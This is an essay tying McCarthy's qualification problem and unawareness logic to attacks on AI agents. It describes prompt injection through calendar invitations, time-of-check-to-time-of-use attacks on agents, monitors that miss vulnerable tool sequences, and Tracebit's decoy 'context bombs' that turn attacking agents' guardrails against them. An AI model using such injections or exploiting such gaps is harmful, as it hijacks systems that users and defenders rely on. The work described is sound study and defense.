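# How adversaries exploit the unstated assumptions of AI agents

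## Plans and the conditions they leave unstated

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as search, email or a command line. To move a meeting, for example, it may read the user's calendar, pick a free hour and send new invitations. This plan works only if the calendar is current, the colleague's address belongs to the colleague and the mail server is running. Nobody writes these conditions into the plan, and this ordinarily does little harm because most of them hold most of the time. An adversary is someone who gains if a plan fails or is diverted, and who acts to make that happen. They can search the conditions a plan depends on for one they can make false. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI agent will read it so that the agent does what the attacker wants.

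The difficulty of stating every condition a plan depends on is older than language models. In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy traced it to his 1960 proposal for a program with common sense, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by deduction. Anyone who tried to write down all the conditions under which an ordinary action succeeds found that there were always more to add.

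From here on, an unstated assumption is a condition that a plan needs in order to succeed and that the planner has neither written down nor checked. If the planner writes "this assumes the calendar is current", they are still assuming it, but a colleague can now see this and object. If they check the calendar, they no longer have to assume it was current at that moment, but they may well still assume it will stay current.

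Unstated assumptions come in three kinds, which differ in what it would take to uncover them. In one kind, the planner knows the condition but leaves it out. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird were a penguin and the customer complained about money wasted on a top, the judge would side with the builder. Both parties expect the unusual case to be mentioned, so saying nothing implies the usual one. McCarthy points out that this convention would still work, though clumsily, even if most caged birds were penguins. People do the same with AI assistants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that users tend to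 omit what seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably interpret the request in several ways.

Other conditions are ones the planner has never thought of but would recognise immediately if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a travel agent who searches a database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none and tells the client that there are none. The answer depends on the database being complete, which the travel agent probably had not considered but would agree to at once if the client raised it.

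Some conditions have not occurred to anyone involved. McCarthy's 1982 draft *A Bird Can Fly* takes up a challenge from Marvin Minsky, who doubted that logic could express what everyone knows about birds and flight. McCarthy wrote that amending "birds can fly" to "birds that are not ostriches can fly" invites further amendments without limit, including some "that no-one has ever heard of before". No database of common sense can contain those, since they are not yet part of anyone's common sense. Not having conceived of a possibility at all is called unawareness, which is different from thinking the possibility unlikely. More careful writing deals with the conditions a planner knows, and a good questioner or a checklist can draw out those the planner would recognise, but neither method reveals a condition that has not occurred to the questioner either.

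Real requests mix these kinds of omission. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of questions that a researcher reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit of scope such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Because the study included only reworded questions, these numbers don't measure how often requests are incomplete in general. But they suggest that users leave information out for different reasons. A researcher who omits the period probably had one in mind, whereas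 one who omits the technical term may have learned it only from the agent's first answer.

### The rowboat and the inventive dunce

The conditions for an action to succeed cannot all be listed in advance, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, be unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still be able to think of another.

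He develops the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six get across? Saul Amarel, another early AI researcher, had shown how to represent the puzzle compactly for a computer. Three digits count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and must end at 000. One solution is 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000. In this form, the computer has only a few states to search.

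McCarthy was interested in the step from the English text to the three digits. He imagines giving the puzzle to someone who thinks for a while and then proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When we object that the text mentions no bridge, the man replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If we exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and after that a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. McCarthy calls him "an inventive dunce". When we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. If we amend the text to rule out those problems, he says that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

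The dunce is irritating because he is right about the logic. Neither the English nor its translation into formal logic entails that there is no bridge or that the boat is sound. McCarthy considers it cheating to fix this by adding a sentence to the puzzle saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. People solve the puzzle without such a sentence, and the only version without loopholes might amount to stating Amarel's three digits in English, which would do the step that McCarthy wanted a program to do by itself. Some of the dunce's proposals, the bridge and the helicopter, are ways to succeed that the planner overlooked, while others, the leak and the sea monster, are ways to fail. In security, the second group does the damage, but an attacker gets in through something like the first, a route that the defender's description left out.

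### Concluding that nothing is wrong

A sensible reader of the puzzle concludes that there is no bridge, but this cannot be deduced from the text. In mathematical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, a property called monotonicity. The reader's conclusion lacks this property. If someone adds the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream", the reader withdraws the conclusion, although the new sentence contradicts nothing in the original text. This kind of inference is called default reasoning, in which one concludes that nothing abnormal is present unless the known facts indicate otherwise.

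Circumscription is McCarthy's way of making default reasoning exact. The reasoner first accepts a rule with an open exception: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then supposes that the only things that prevent it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If no missing oar or leak follows from the facts, the boat counts as usable. In the later version of the theory a single predicate, *ab* for "abnormal", stands in for every possible obstacle. McCarthy's own examples concern birds and flight. For the rowboat, the rule looks like this:

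∀x ( boat(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → usable(x) )

The formula means that every boat that is not abnormal is usable. Alone, it is nearly empty, because it amounts to saying that a boat can be used unless it can't. Circumscription makes it useful by also requiring the set of abnormal things to be as small as the known facts permit. Suppose we know that *b* is a boat and that leaking boats are abnormal, but nothing we know implies that *b* leaks. If the reasoner may also choose which boats leak so as to minimize abnormality, the smallest possible set of abnormal things is empty, so *b* is not abnormal and the formula implies that *b* is usable. If we then learn that *b* leaks, every admissible set of abnormal things must include *b*, and the formula no longer implies anything about whether *b* is usable. Concluding that *b* is unusable would take a separate rule.

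Everything is abnormal in some respect, so McCarthy attaches abnormality to aspects of a thing. A boat with peeling paint is abnormal in its appearance but may still be normal as a means of crossing. He also has to let the language treat "something wrong with the boat" as an item it can talk about, a slightly odd kind of object that he concedes the method requires. This keeps the list of obstacles open-ended. When someone discovers a new obstacle, they add one more rule of the form "this makes a boat abnormal" and leave the original formula unchanged.

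The reasoner has not inspected the boat, so its conclusion that nothing prevents the crossing is only a statement about what it knows. McCarthy is explicit that the conclusion's correctness depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account. A puzzle meets that condition by convention, because it contains only the objects in the text and those that common sense derives from the text. At a real river the conclusion would be a hypothesis, so McCarthy treats circumscription as a rule of inference for someone solving a puzzle but only as "a rule of conjecture" for someone at the river. A program that has based a plan on such a conjecture can carry out the plan immediately or first look for further facts that might upset it. The theory does not specify which the program should do, or how long it should look.

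McCarthy gives two arguments against the intuitive view that we ignore bridges and sea monsters because they are improbable. The first is that no one could estimate the probability of the setting itself, with its cannibals and their peculiar rule of conduct, so the probability of a bridge given that setting is hard to take seriously. The second argument is stronger. Assigning probabilities requires a sample space, the set of all the possibilities under consideration, but people arrive at the normal interpretation of the puzzle before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters at all. By 1985 he had added that circumscription lets new cases come in without any change to the existing axioms, so that "there is no fixed space of all possibilities".

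The argument is good against the claim that probability makes default reasoning unnecessary, but weaker against using probability for obstacles that somebody has already named. A ferry company could count how often its boats leak, and McCarthy himself grants that numbers would be fine where we have them. A defender of probability can also assign a small probability to "something else goes wrong". That is prudent and may lead a planner to keep a reserve, but it doesn't identify what might go wrong, so no one can use it to decide what to inspect.

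### The potato in the tailpipe

In a second stock example, nobody checks for a potato in the tailpipe before starting a car, although a blocked pipe makes it impossible to start the engine. Michael Thielscher, who credits the example to McCarthy, calls this ignorance rational in *The Qualification Problem* (2001) and gives two reasons. The potato is only one of a great many possible obstacles, and no driver can rule out all of them. Even a driver who checks the pipe can't be sure that nothing will block it while they walk round to the door, sit down and reach for the key.

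His first reason is more about feasibility than odds. If the plan treated "there is no potato in the tailpipe" the same way as "the driver has the key", the driver would have to verify it before concluding that the car can start. The driver would also have to verify every other remote condition, and could never finish a plan to drive anywhere. The driver therefore has to assume that the tailpipe is clear until there is a hint that it isn't. Looking into the pipe can still be worthwhile, for example when the driver sees potato peelings on the bumper, and in Thielscher's theory the default assumption then no longer applies.

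The second reason is that a check establishes a fact about the moment of checking, and the action happens later. This is the more awkward reason for anyone who hopes to turn assumptions into checks. Checking that the pipe is clear still requires assuming that it will stay clear until the key is turned. A second look just before turning the key would shorten that interval but not eliminate it.

The potato example also illustrates a fault that Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987 in the simplest form of circumscription. Suppose someone puts a potato into the pipe and then tries to start the engine. Common sense predicts that the potato goes in and the engine does not start. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996), which gives an earlier version of the argument, shows that a reasoner who merely minimizes the number of abnormalities could reach a different conclusion. It could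 suppose that the potato was unexpectedly too heavy to lift, so that it never reached the pipe and the engine starts normally. Each story contains one abnormality, so counting them gives no reason to prefer the sensible one. Thielscher's remedy is to consider causes and have the reasoner assume away abnormalities that lack an explanation. The person's action explains the blocked pipe, but nothing explains the unliftable potato. Even assuming that things are normal therefore requires some knowledge of how the world works.

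Thielscher's 1996 theory also allows for an action to fail even after the reasoner has ruled out every cause it knows of. He calls such a failure "miraculous" and says it merely shows that our knowledge of the world is partial. This is the closest the theory comes to accounting for a condition no one has thought of, and it does so only after the action has failed.

The same paper describes a car parked in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", an idea that Thielscher owes to Erik Sandewall. Waiting there can either change nothing or leave a potato in the tail pipe. So a person who blocks pipes on purpose appeared in this literature quite early. In the model, however, the potato arrives at random during the wait, and the marauder does not choose when to act or which car to block.

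### How an AI agent assumes something it never represents

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, a software agent made by OpenAI, works, and AI agents generally follow the same basic pattern. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. The model's context is all the text it reads before its next step, including instructions,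 retrieved pages and tool results.

The harness labels each item in the context by role to indicate how much weight it should have, with the system's and the developer's text above the user's. But the model receives everything, including the user's request, a file on the disk and an email from a stranger, as one sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, which only ever predicts the next token.

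In a program built on circumscription, the predicate *ab* is in the knowledge base, and an engineer can look up which abnormalities the program assumes are absent. A language-model agent's context may contain nothing equivalent. McCarthy had already suggested that we can ascribe beliefs to programs that do not reason in formal sentences, based on what they do, and that we then find them jumping to conclusions as well. In that spirit, an agent assumes a condition when its course of action would go wrong if the condition were false, nothing in its context states the condition, and no step in its procedure tests it. An assumption in this sense is a fact about how the agent's success depends on the world. It need not be stored as a sentence in the network, though training has plainly given the model expectations about what is usual.

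Wen and colleagues observed some of those expectations in three research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4. They took questions from three collections of research tasks, removed scope limits, technical terms or stated preferences, and gave the agents both versions. When details were missing, the agents often went ahead without asking for them, and their answers met the original need less well. The words in their search queries came less from the user's question and more from the model's learned knowledge. Wen and colleagues inferred this by elimination, attributing a word to learned knowledge when they could not find it in the question, the earlier searches or the retrieved documents. The citations supported the answers' claims about as well as they did with the full questions, so a reader who checked them would have had no sign that the agent had answered a somewhat different question.

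An agent may also assume that what it read in one tool call is still true when it acts on it in a later one. Computer security calls this weakness time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it in AI agents, where the agent "assumes the environment remains unchanged" between the two calls. To find out how common the pattern is, Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. They excluded the prompt-injection tasks and those that need only one tool call, and examined the remaining 66 by hand. In 56 of them, an earlier call reads the state of something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call relies on that state being the same. The count involved no attacker, so it measures opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks. However, the labels come from the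 tasks' reference solutions rather than a particular model's behaviour, so a more capable agent that follows the same steps has the same weakness.

Lilienthal and Hong's defenses only partly worked, as the potato example would suggest. In the messaging environment, merging two tool calls into one operation cut the average interval from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which gives an attacker far less time but still some. Listing the risky combinations in advance did worse. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and mark every pair that could form a check followed by a use. A monitor working from those marks detected only a quarter of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the plans that their own agent produced. They attribute the misses to a lack of context, since the tool descriptions alone do not show what the user wanted or what the agent was planning.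 A current model would presumably mark the pairs better than GPT-4o did, but it would still lack that context if it saw only the descriptions.

The interval is easier to exploit on the open web, because a page's owner can change the page while an agent is deciding where to click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports follow-on work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

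## How an adversary changes the risk of an unstated assumption

The tail pipe marauder in Thielscher's model inserts his potato at random, so a driver can treat the risk like that of bad weather. But a marauder who wants a particular driver to miss a particular flight will choose that driver's car on the morning of the flight. The driver never checked the tail pipe because potatoes are rarely found there, but that is no longer a good reason when someone is targeting him.

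The same reasoning applies to plans in general. Written out as numbered premises, it is easier to test:

1. Every plan needs some conditions that the planner has not listed. (This is the qualification problem.)
2. Nobody checks a condition that nobody has listed.
3. An adversary can make some of these conditions false for less than they would gain by it.
4. The adversary can find at least one such condition.

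The unlisted conditions are therefore part of the plan's attack surface, meaning the parts of a system or its surroundings that an adversary can use to affect what the system does.

An adversary doesn't need to be cleverer than the planner. They only have to find one assumed condition that is easy to make false, and they can spend all their time looking for it.

### What belongs to the attack surface

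The term "attack surface" comes from an attempt to measure whether Windows was getting safer. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Michael Howard (2003) reports that the academics he asked could not say how to compare the security of two versions of a product. So Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, counted the features that an attacker could try, whether or not they had flaws. He used past vulnerabilities to list 17 kinds of entry point, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 by the severity of the threat. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. He warned that the score does not measure code quality, and that a vendor could lower it artificially by putting several functions behind one entry point.

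*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) turned this into a definition with three dimensions: the processes and data that an adversary wants to control or uses along the way; the channels through which the adversary reaches them, with their protocols; and access rights. More of any of these makes the attack surface larger. Jeannette Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata later narrowed the definition to the methods, channels and data items that an attacker can use to cause damage. They included stored data, which AI agents read often, because an attacker can write to a file that the system reads later.

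Howard and colleagues also define a vulnerability, as a difference between two sets of behaviours:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Beh is the set of all sequences of steps a system can go through, so Vul contains whatever the actual system can do that its designers did not intend. In the paper's example, a program should process text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer text containing code, and the program will execute that code. The programmer's unstated assumption was that nobody would send text longer than 512 characters.

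The formula requires a description of the intended behaviour, which takes one line for a length check. Nobody has a comparable description for "move my meeting to a free hour", so for an AI agent people mostly discover the difference case by case. Howard's list has a related weakness. He compiled it from past attacks, so it could not include entry points of a kind nobody had yet attacked. Turning features off partly makes up for this because, as Howard points out, no one can attack a feature that is not running, even if it has an undiscovered flaw.

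A condition such as "the calendar is current" belongs to the attack surface if an adversary can make it false through some channel or file, even though the condition is not itself a process, channel or file. An adversary can do this if strangers can add events to the calendar by sending invitations.

### Failure by chance and failure by selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a calculation about a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that a googol of these (10^100) make the program misbehave. This is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, but as a fraction of all possible inputs it is only 10^−2,300. If the program had received a billion random inputs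 a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, it would have received about 4 × 10^26 inputs, and the expected number of bad ones would be below 10^−2,270.

Neither random testing nor an adversary trying random inputs would ever find the fault, but an adversary can study the program and work out what a bad input has to look like. Someone who notices that a program doesn't check the length of a text can simply write a long one, however many harmless inputs there are. A character in the dialogue adds that the selection matters more than the adversary. Any process that steadily favours bad states can reach ones that chance would not.

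The calculation shows that bad inputs can exist without ever turning up by chance, but not that anyone can find them, so the fourth premise needs its own evidence. For example, cryptographers design hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given fingerprint. This is meant to hold even though, with 256-bit fingerprints, an average of 2^7,744 different one-kilobyte inputs share each one.

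Ordinary software often relies on assumptions that hold for random inputs but can fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. A hash table, for example, is a common way of storing items so that a program can find them quickly. The program computes a slot number for each item, and searching is fast as long as the items spread over many slots, as random items do. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* describes how an attacker can compute items that all go into the same slot, so that the program may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. For 100,000 items, that is about five billion comparisons. The attack worked against real programs, including Bro, which monitors networks for intruders. It overwhelmed a Bro server using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides.

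A different calculation shows what happens when a plan has many conditions. Suppose a plan depends on 10,000 independent conditions, each of which fails by chance once in ten million runs. The probability that at least one fails in a given run is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^10,000 ≈ 10,000 × 10^−7 = 0.001

or one run in a thousand. Many planners would accept that, since checking 10,000 conditions every time could easily cost more than the occasional failure. Now suppose that an adversary controls just one of the conditions. They can spoil any run they like, including the one that matters most. If the planner starts checking the other 9,999 conditions, accidents become ten thousand times rarer, but the adversary succeeds as often as before.

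Much of an adversary's advantage comes from choosing when to act. Cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions, may consist of only two to five messages, yet people find errors in well-known ones years after publication. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham attribute these errors to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare the designer's task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

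For accidents, a planner can rank conditions by how often they fail and how much each failure costs. An adversary ranks them differently. Making condition *i* false is worth their while if

gain(i) > cost of finding it + cost of making it false

where the costs include the risk of punishment. The natural frequency of failure does not appear in this formula, and the two rankings can be almost opposite. For the agent that moves a meeting, the mail server probably goes down now and then, but an outsider would have to mount a serious attack to bring it down on purpose. A calendar invitation whose description gives the agent orders practically never occurs by accident, and it costs an attacker one email. A planner who starts with the most frequent failures would deal with the server and might never get to the invitation. Where someone gains from a failure, then, the cost of making the condition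 false replaces its natural frequency as the measure of risk. One can still count attacks and estimate a probability from the count, but the estimate becomes outdated as soon as somebody publishes a tool that makes the attack cheaper.

An adversary can cause failures that would almost never happen by chance. Chance is enough to expose more common failures, since a condition that fails once in ten million runs would fail about a hundred times in a billion. One reader made a broader claim in the comments on CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 post by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, arguing that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human opponent. Another reader gave a counterexample. Some document formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string of bytes, and a program may assume that the string does not also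 occur inside the attachment. With a good source of randomness, it never will. But if the program derives the string from the machine's identity, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows these can predict the string and put it into a file. No ordinary file would ever contain the string, but the commenter guessed that an adversary could raise the chance of a match to one in a hundred or more.

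### Reaching a condition and finding it

Some conditions are out of any outsider's reach. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces (2015)* gives the example of installation routines that stay in an operating system after setup. Nothing runs them again, so a false assumption in one is unlikely to matter for security. Someone who can only send emails to an AI agent's user cannot change the model's weights or the computer's clock. However, what outsiders can reach changes over time. Once the user connects the agent to a web browser, anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence the agent, even though nobody has altered its plan.

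An attacker's gain also depends on how widely the target is used. Howard observes that attackers seldom bother with products that few people use, and that they prefer features that run by default because more machines have them. An attacker who finds a false assumption in a popular agent can exploit it against many users without repeating the search. A homemade agent with the same fault may be safe simply because it isn't worth an attacker's time, at least while finding such faults takes a lot of work.

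In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson uses an imaginary program to show that an attacker has to search far less than a defender. The program has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender finds it at 10%, but his figures give about 1%, since ten million hours is a hundredth of a billion. This makes his case stronger. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires.

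This result depends on the attacker and defender finding different bugs. If both search by the same method, they will tend to find the same bugs first, and the defender's extra hours will help more. This may be increasingly common now that both sides can use the same AI models. However, a defender who finds a bug still has to repair it before the attacker uses it.

Anderson also mentions an exception to the second premise. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, which a missing length check can cause, then a new compiler might remove all of them at once, including those nobody has found. An attacker could then no longer exploit the conditions involved, even though the programmers had never listed or checked them.

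### Failures that look harmless

Felten uses the term "harmless failures" for cases where an adversary can cause something odd but not directly damaging. He argues that a clever adversary can sometimes combine several of them into something dangerous, and that people are bad at judging which ones are harmless. Still, many unstated assumptions could fail without hurting anyone, and an adversary would gain nothing by attacking those.

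His example is the domain donotreply.com. Companies that did not want answers to their automatic emails often gave the sender as donotreply@donotreply.com, although they did not own the domain. Chet Faliszek had bought it in 2000 as a lark, according to the blog Shostack + Friends (2008), which relates a Washington Post story by Brian Krebs. People replied anyway, and Faliszek received messages meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, as well as network diagrams and vulnerability data from a bank. Felten adds that when a company sent an email to a wrong address, the error notice also went to Faliszek, sometimes with a copy of the original. Some of these copies contained bank account statements or information about military bases in Iraq.

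Faliszek was not attacking anyone, but a thief could have registered the name first for the same small fee. The companies relied on mail to that address going nowhere. This had presumably been true for years before anyone bought the domain, but that record didn't show how cheaply someone could change it.

Felten describes two ways the companies could have avoided the trouble. They could have thought carefully about what mail might arrive at the address, which would have worked only if somebody had remembered the error notices. Or they could have decided that sending mail to a stranger's domain was bad practice and stopped, without working out what harm it might do. He prefers the second because it does not depend on being clever, though it does depend on noticing that something is odd. Felten assumes that the companies had noticed something odd and had dismissed the replies as harmless, but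 a reader objected that it may never have occurred to them that anyone would reply, or that a machine would use the address. If the reader is right, Felten's rule would not have helped, because the companies had not seen that anything was wrong.

Eliminating every oddity in a large system is impossible, but developers can roughly prioritize them by how easily an adversary could cause them. A failure that any stranger can cause for a few dollars deserves attention before one that requires breaking into the building, even if nobody can yet say what harm either would do.

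### Attackers have unstated assumptions too

An attacker's plan also depends on unstated conditions, many of which the defender controls. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed using the weaknesses of language models to defend against AI agents that carry out attacks. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, tested a simple version of this defense in July 2026.

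For the experiment in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the researchers built an account on Amazon's cloud service with about 300 resources, designed to look like a real company's. They left misconfigurations in it that opened ten paths of attack. Each agent received the access keys of a user with few privileges, and instructions to explore the whole account and achieve as much as possible without destroying anything. In some runs, the account also contained one decoy secret, an entry in the store where a company keeps its passwords and keys. Its value was a short text on a subject that the attacking model's safety measures block. For Western models this was dangerous biology, and for Chinese models running on Chinese providers' servers it was politics that is sensitive in China. An agent that read the text would often refuse to go on, or its provider would cut it off. Over 152 runs with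 five models, the averages were:

| Result of the attack | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, became administrator in 93% of the runs without a decoy and in none of the runs with one. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but it still completed a path in only 22% of runs with a decoy, down from 80% without one. Every run that completed a path despite the decoy also triggered its alarm. The attacks had relied on the assumption that nothing in the victim's files could stop the attacker's own model, which the instructions did not mention.

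The effect is large, but the experiment's design probably favoured it. An agent told to explore everything is likely to open the decoy, but one already targeting a specific database might never see it. The figures for individual models are also rough, because each model had only about 15 runs per condition. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes the more basic limit that the method works only against agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to use locally run models that have none. Tracebit had not tested such models.

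A second study from October partly addresses his point. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs with seven models and nine kinds of deception. The researchers excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider, so the remaining results did not depend on guardrails. One of the deceptions was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 ordinary runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the fake report in place. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. The attacking agents' unstated assumption was that a document they found in the victim's account was honest.

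Across all seven models, the nine deceptions together cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra accounted for 8 of those 13, succeeding in 8 of its 10 runs, though it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

Attackers who learn of a planted text can filter it out, but knowing that some items may be deceptive does not tell them which ones are false. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in earlier Tracebit tests, merely warning an agent that it might face deception made it significantly less likely to do the worst damage. A warned agent can check every credential it finds, which takes time and may set off an alarm, or it can proceed without checking and risk using a fake one.

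Still, an attacker usually loses less from a failed attack than the victim loses from a successful one, and the attacker can try again. The average success rate under all nine deceptions was 19%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.81^10, or about 88%. The defender's best hope is to respond to the first alarm before the attacker tries again.

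## Unawareness: formal models of possibilities an agent has not conceived

Two homeowners have no flood insurance. One puts the chance of a flood at one in a million, and the other has never thought about floods. They behave alike, but the first would raise their estimate after seeing a map of the flood plain. The second has no estimate to raise and no reason to look for a map.

Schipper (2014) distinguishes unawareness from two milder conditions, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list all the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can list them but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, she cannot list them all because she has not conceived of some of them.

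A bet can distinguish unawareness from a belief that something has zero probability, as Schipper (2025) explains in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone who gives floods zero probability is certain that there will be none and would stake everything she owns on it. Someone who is unaware of floods would not, because the idea that there will be no flood has not occurred to her either. Whoever offers the bet must avoid mentioning floods, since that would make her aware of them.

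### Knowledge that requires awareness

In the usual logic of knowledge, an agent considers certain states of the world possible and knows whatever is true in all of them. She therefore knows every logical truth, even about things she has never heard of. "Either there will be a flood or there won't" is true in every state, so the homeowner who has never thought of floods supposedly knows it. The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. Each state comes with a list of the sentences she is aware of, and knowledge has two parts:

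Kφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ

Lφ means that the sentence φ is true in all the states the agent considers possible, so she knows it implicitly. Aφ means that φ is on her list. She knows φ explicitly, written Kφ, and can act on it only when both hold.

Most later work adds the assumption that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, warns that this assumption is not harmless, because people can understand each part of a complicated thought without connecting the parts. The companies that used donotreply.com, for example, presumably knew about error notices and knew that the domain was not theirs, but may not have connected the two facts.

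In one of Schipper's examples, two people are unaware of different things. A firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the value by $20, but the buyer has never thought of this. The buyer knows that an innovation might add $20, but the owner has never thought of that. At a price of $100, the owner thinks he is selling something worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth $100 or $120. Both are glad to trade, although neither has private information about whether the lawsuit or the innovation will happen.

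Fagin and Halpern's logic can represent this with four states and two lists, but only from an outside modeler's point of view, because the buyer would learn about the lawsuit if she saw the diagram. Schipper also finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret when it is not explicit, since it would mean that Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

### Why a single set of states is not enough

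Economists usually model uncertainty with one set of states, each a full description of a way the world might be. An event, such as a flood, is the set of states in which it happens. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that such a model cannot represent an agent who is unaware of something, given a few modest conditions on what unawareness means. Their opening example, based on the economist Oliver Hart's experience with his own house, is a man who has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway where he wants it.

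Let Ω be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which the agent knows that event E occurs, and U(E) the states in which she is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "all the other states". The conditions are:

1. If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
2. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular: K(U(E)) = ∅.
3. If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

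The standard model adds that she knows whatever is true in every state, K(Ω) = Ω. The proof then takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the homeowner is unaware of floods. By condition 3, she is unaware of being unaware of them. By condition 1, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of floods. But by condition 2, "she does not know that she is unaware of floods" is true in every state, and in the standard model she knows anything that is true in every state. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which she is unaware of floods.

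Dropping the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true everywhere does not help much. If she still knows whatever follows from what she knows, then being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try a much weaker requirement, that someone who is aware of floods knows that "if there is a flood, there is a flood". Combined with the three conditions, even this allows only agents who are aware of everything or aware of nothing.

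They trace the trouble to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. If the agent has never thought of floods, then "there will be a flood" should be neither true nor false in the states she has in mind.

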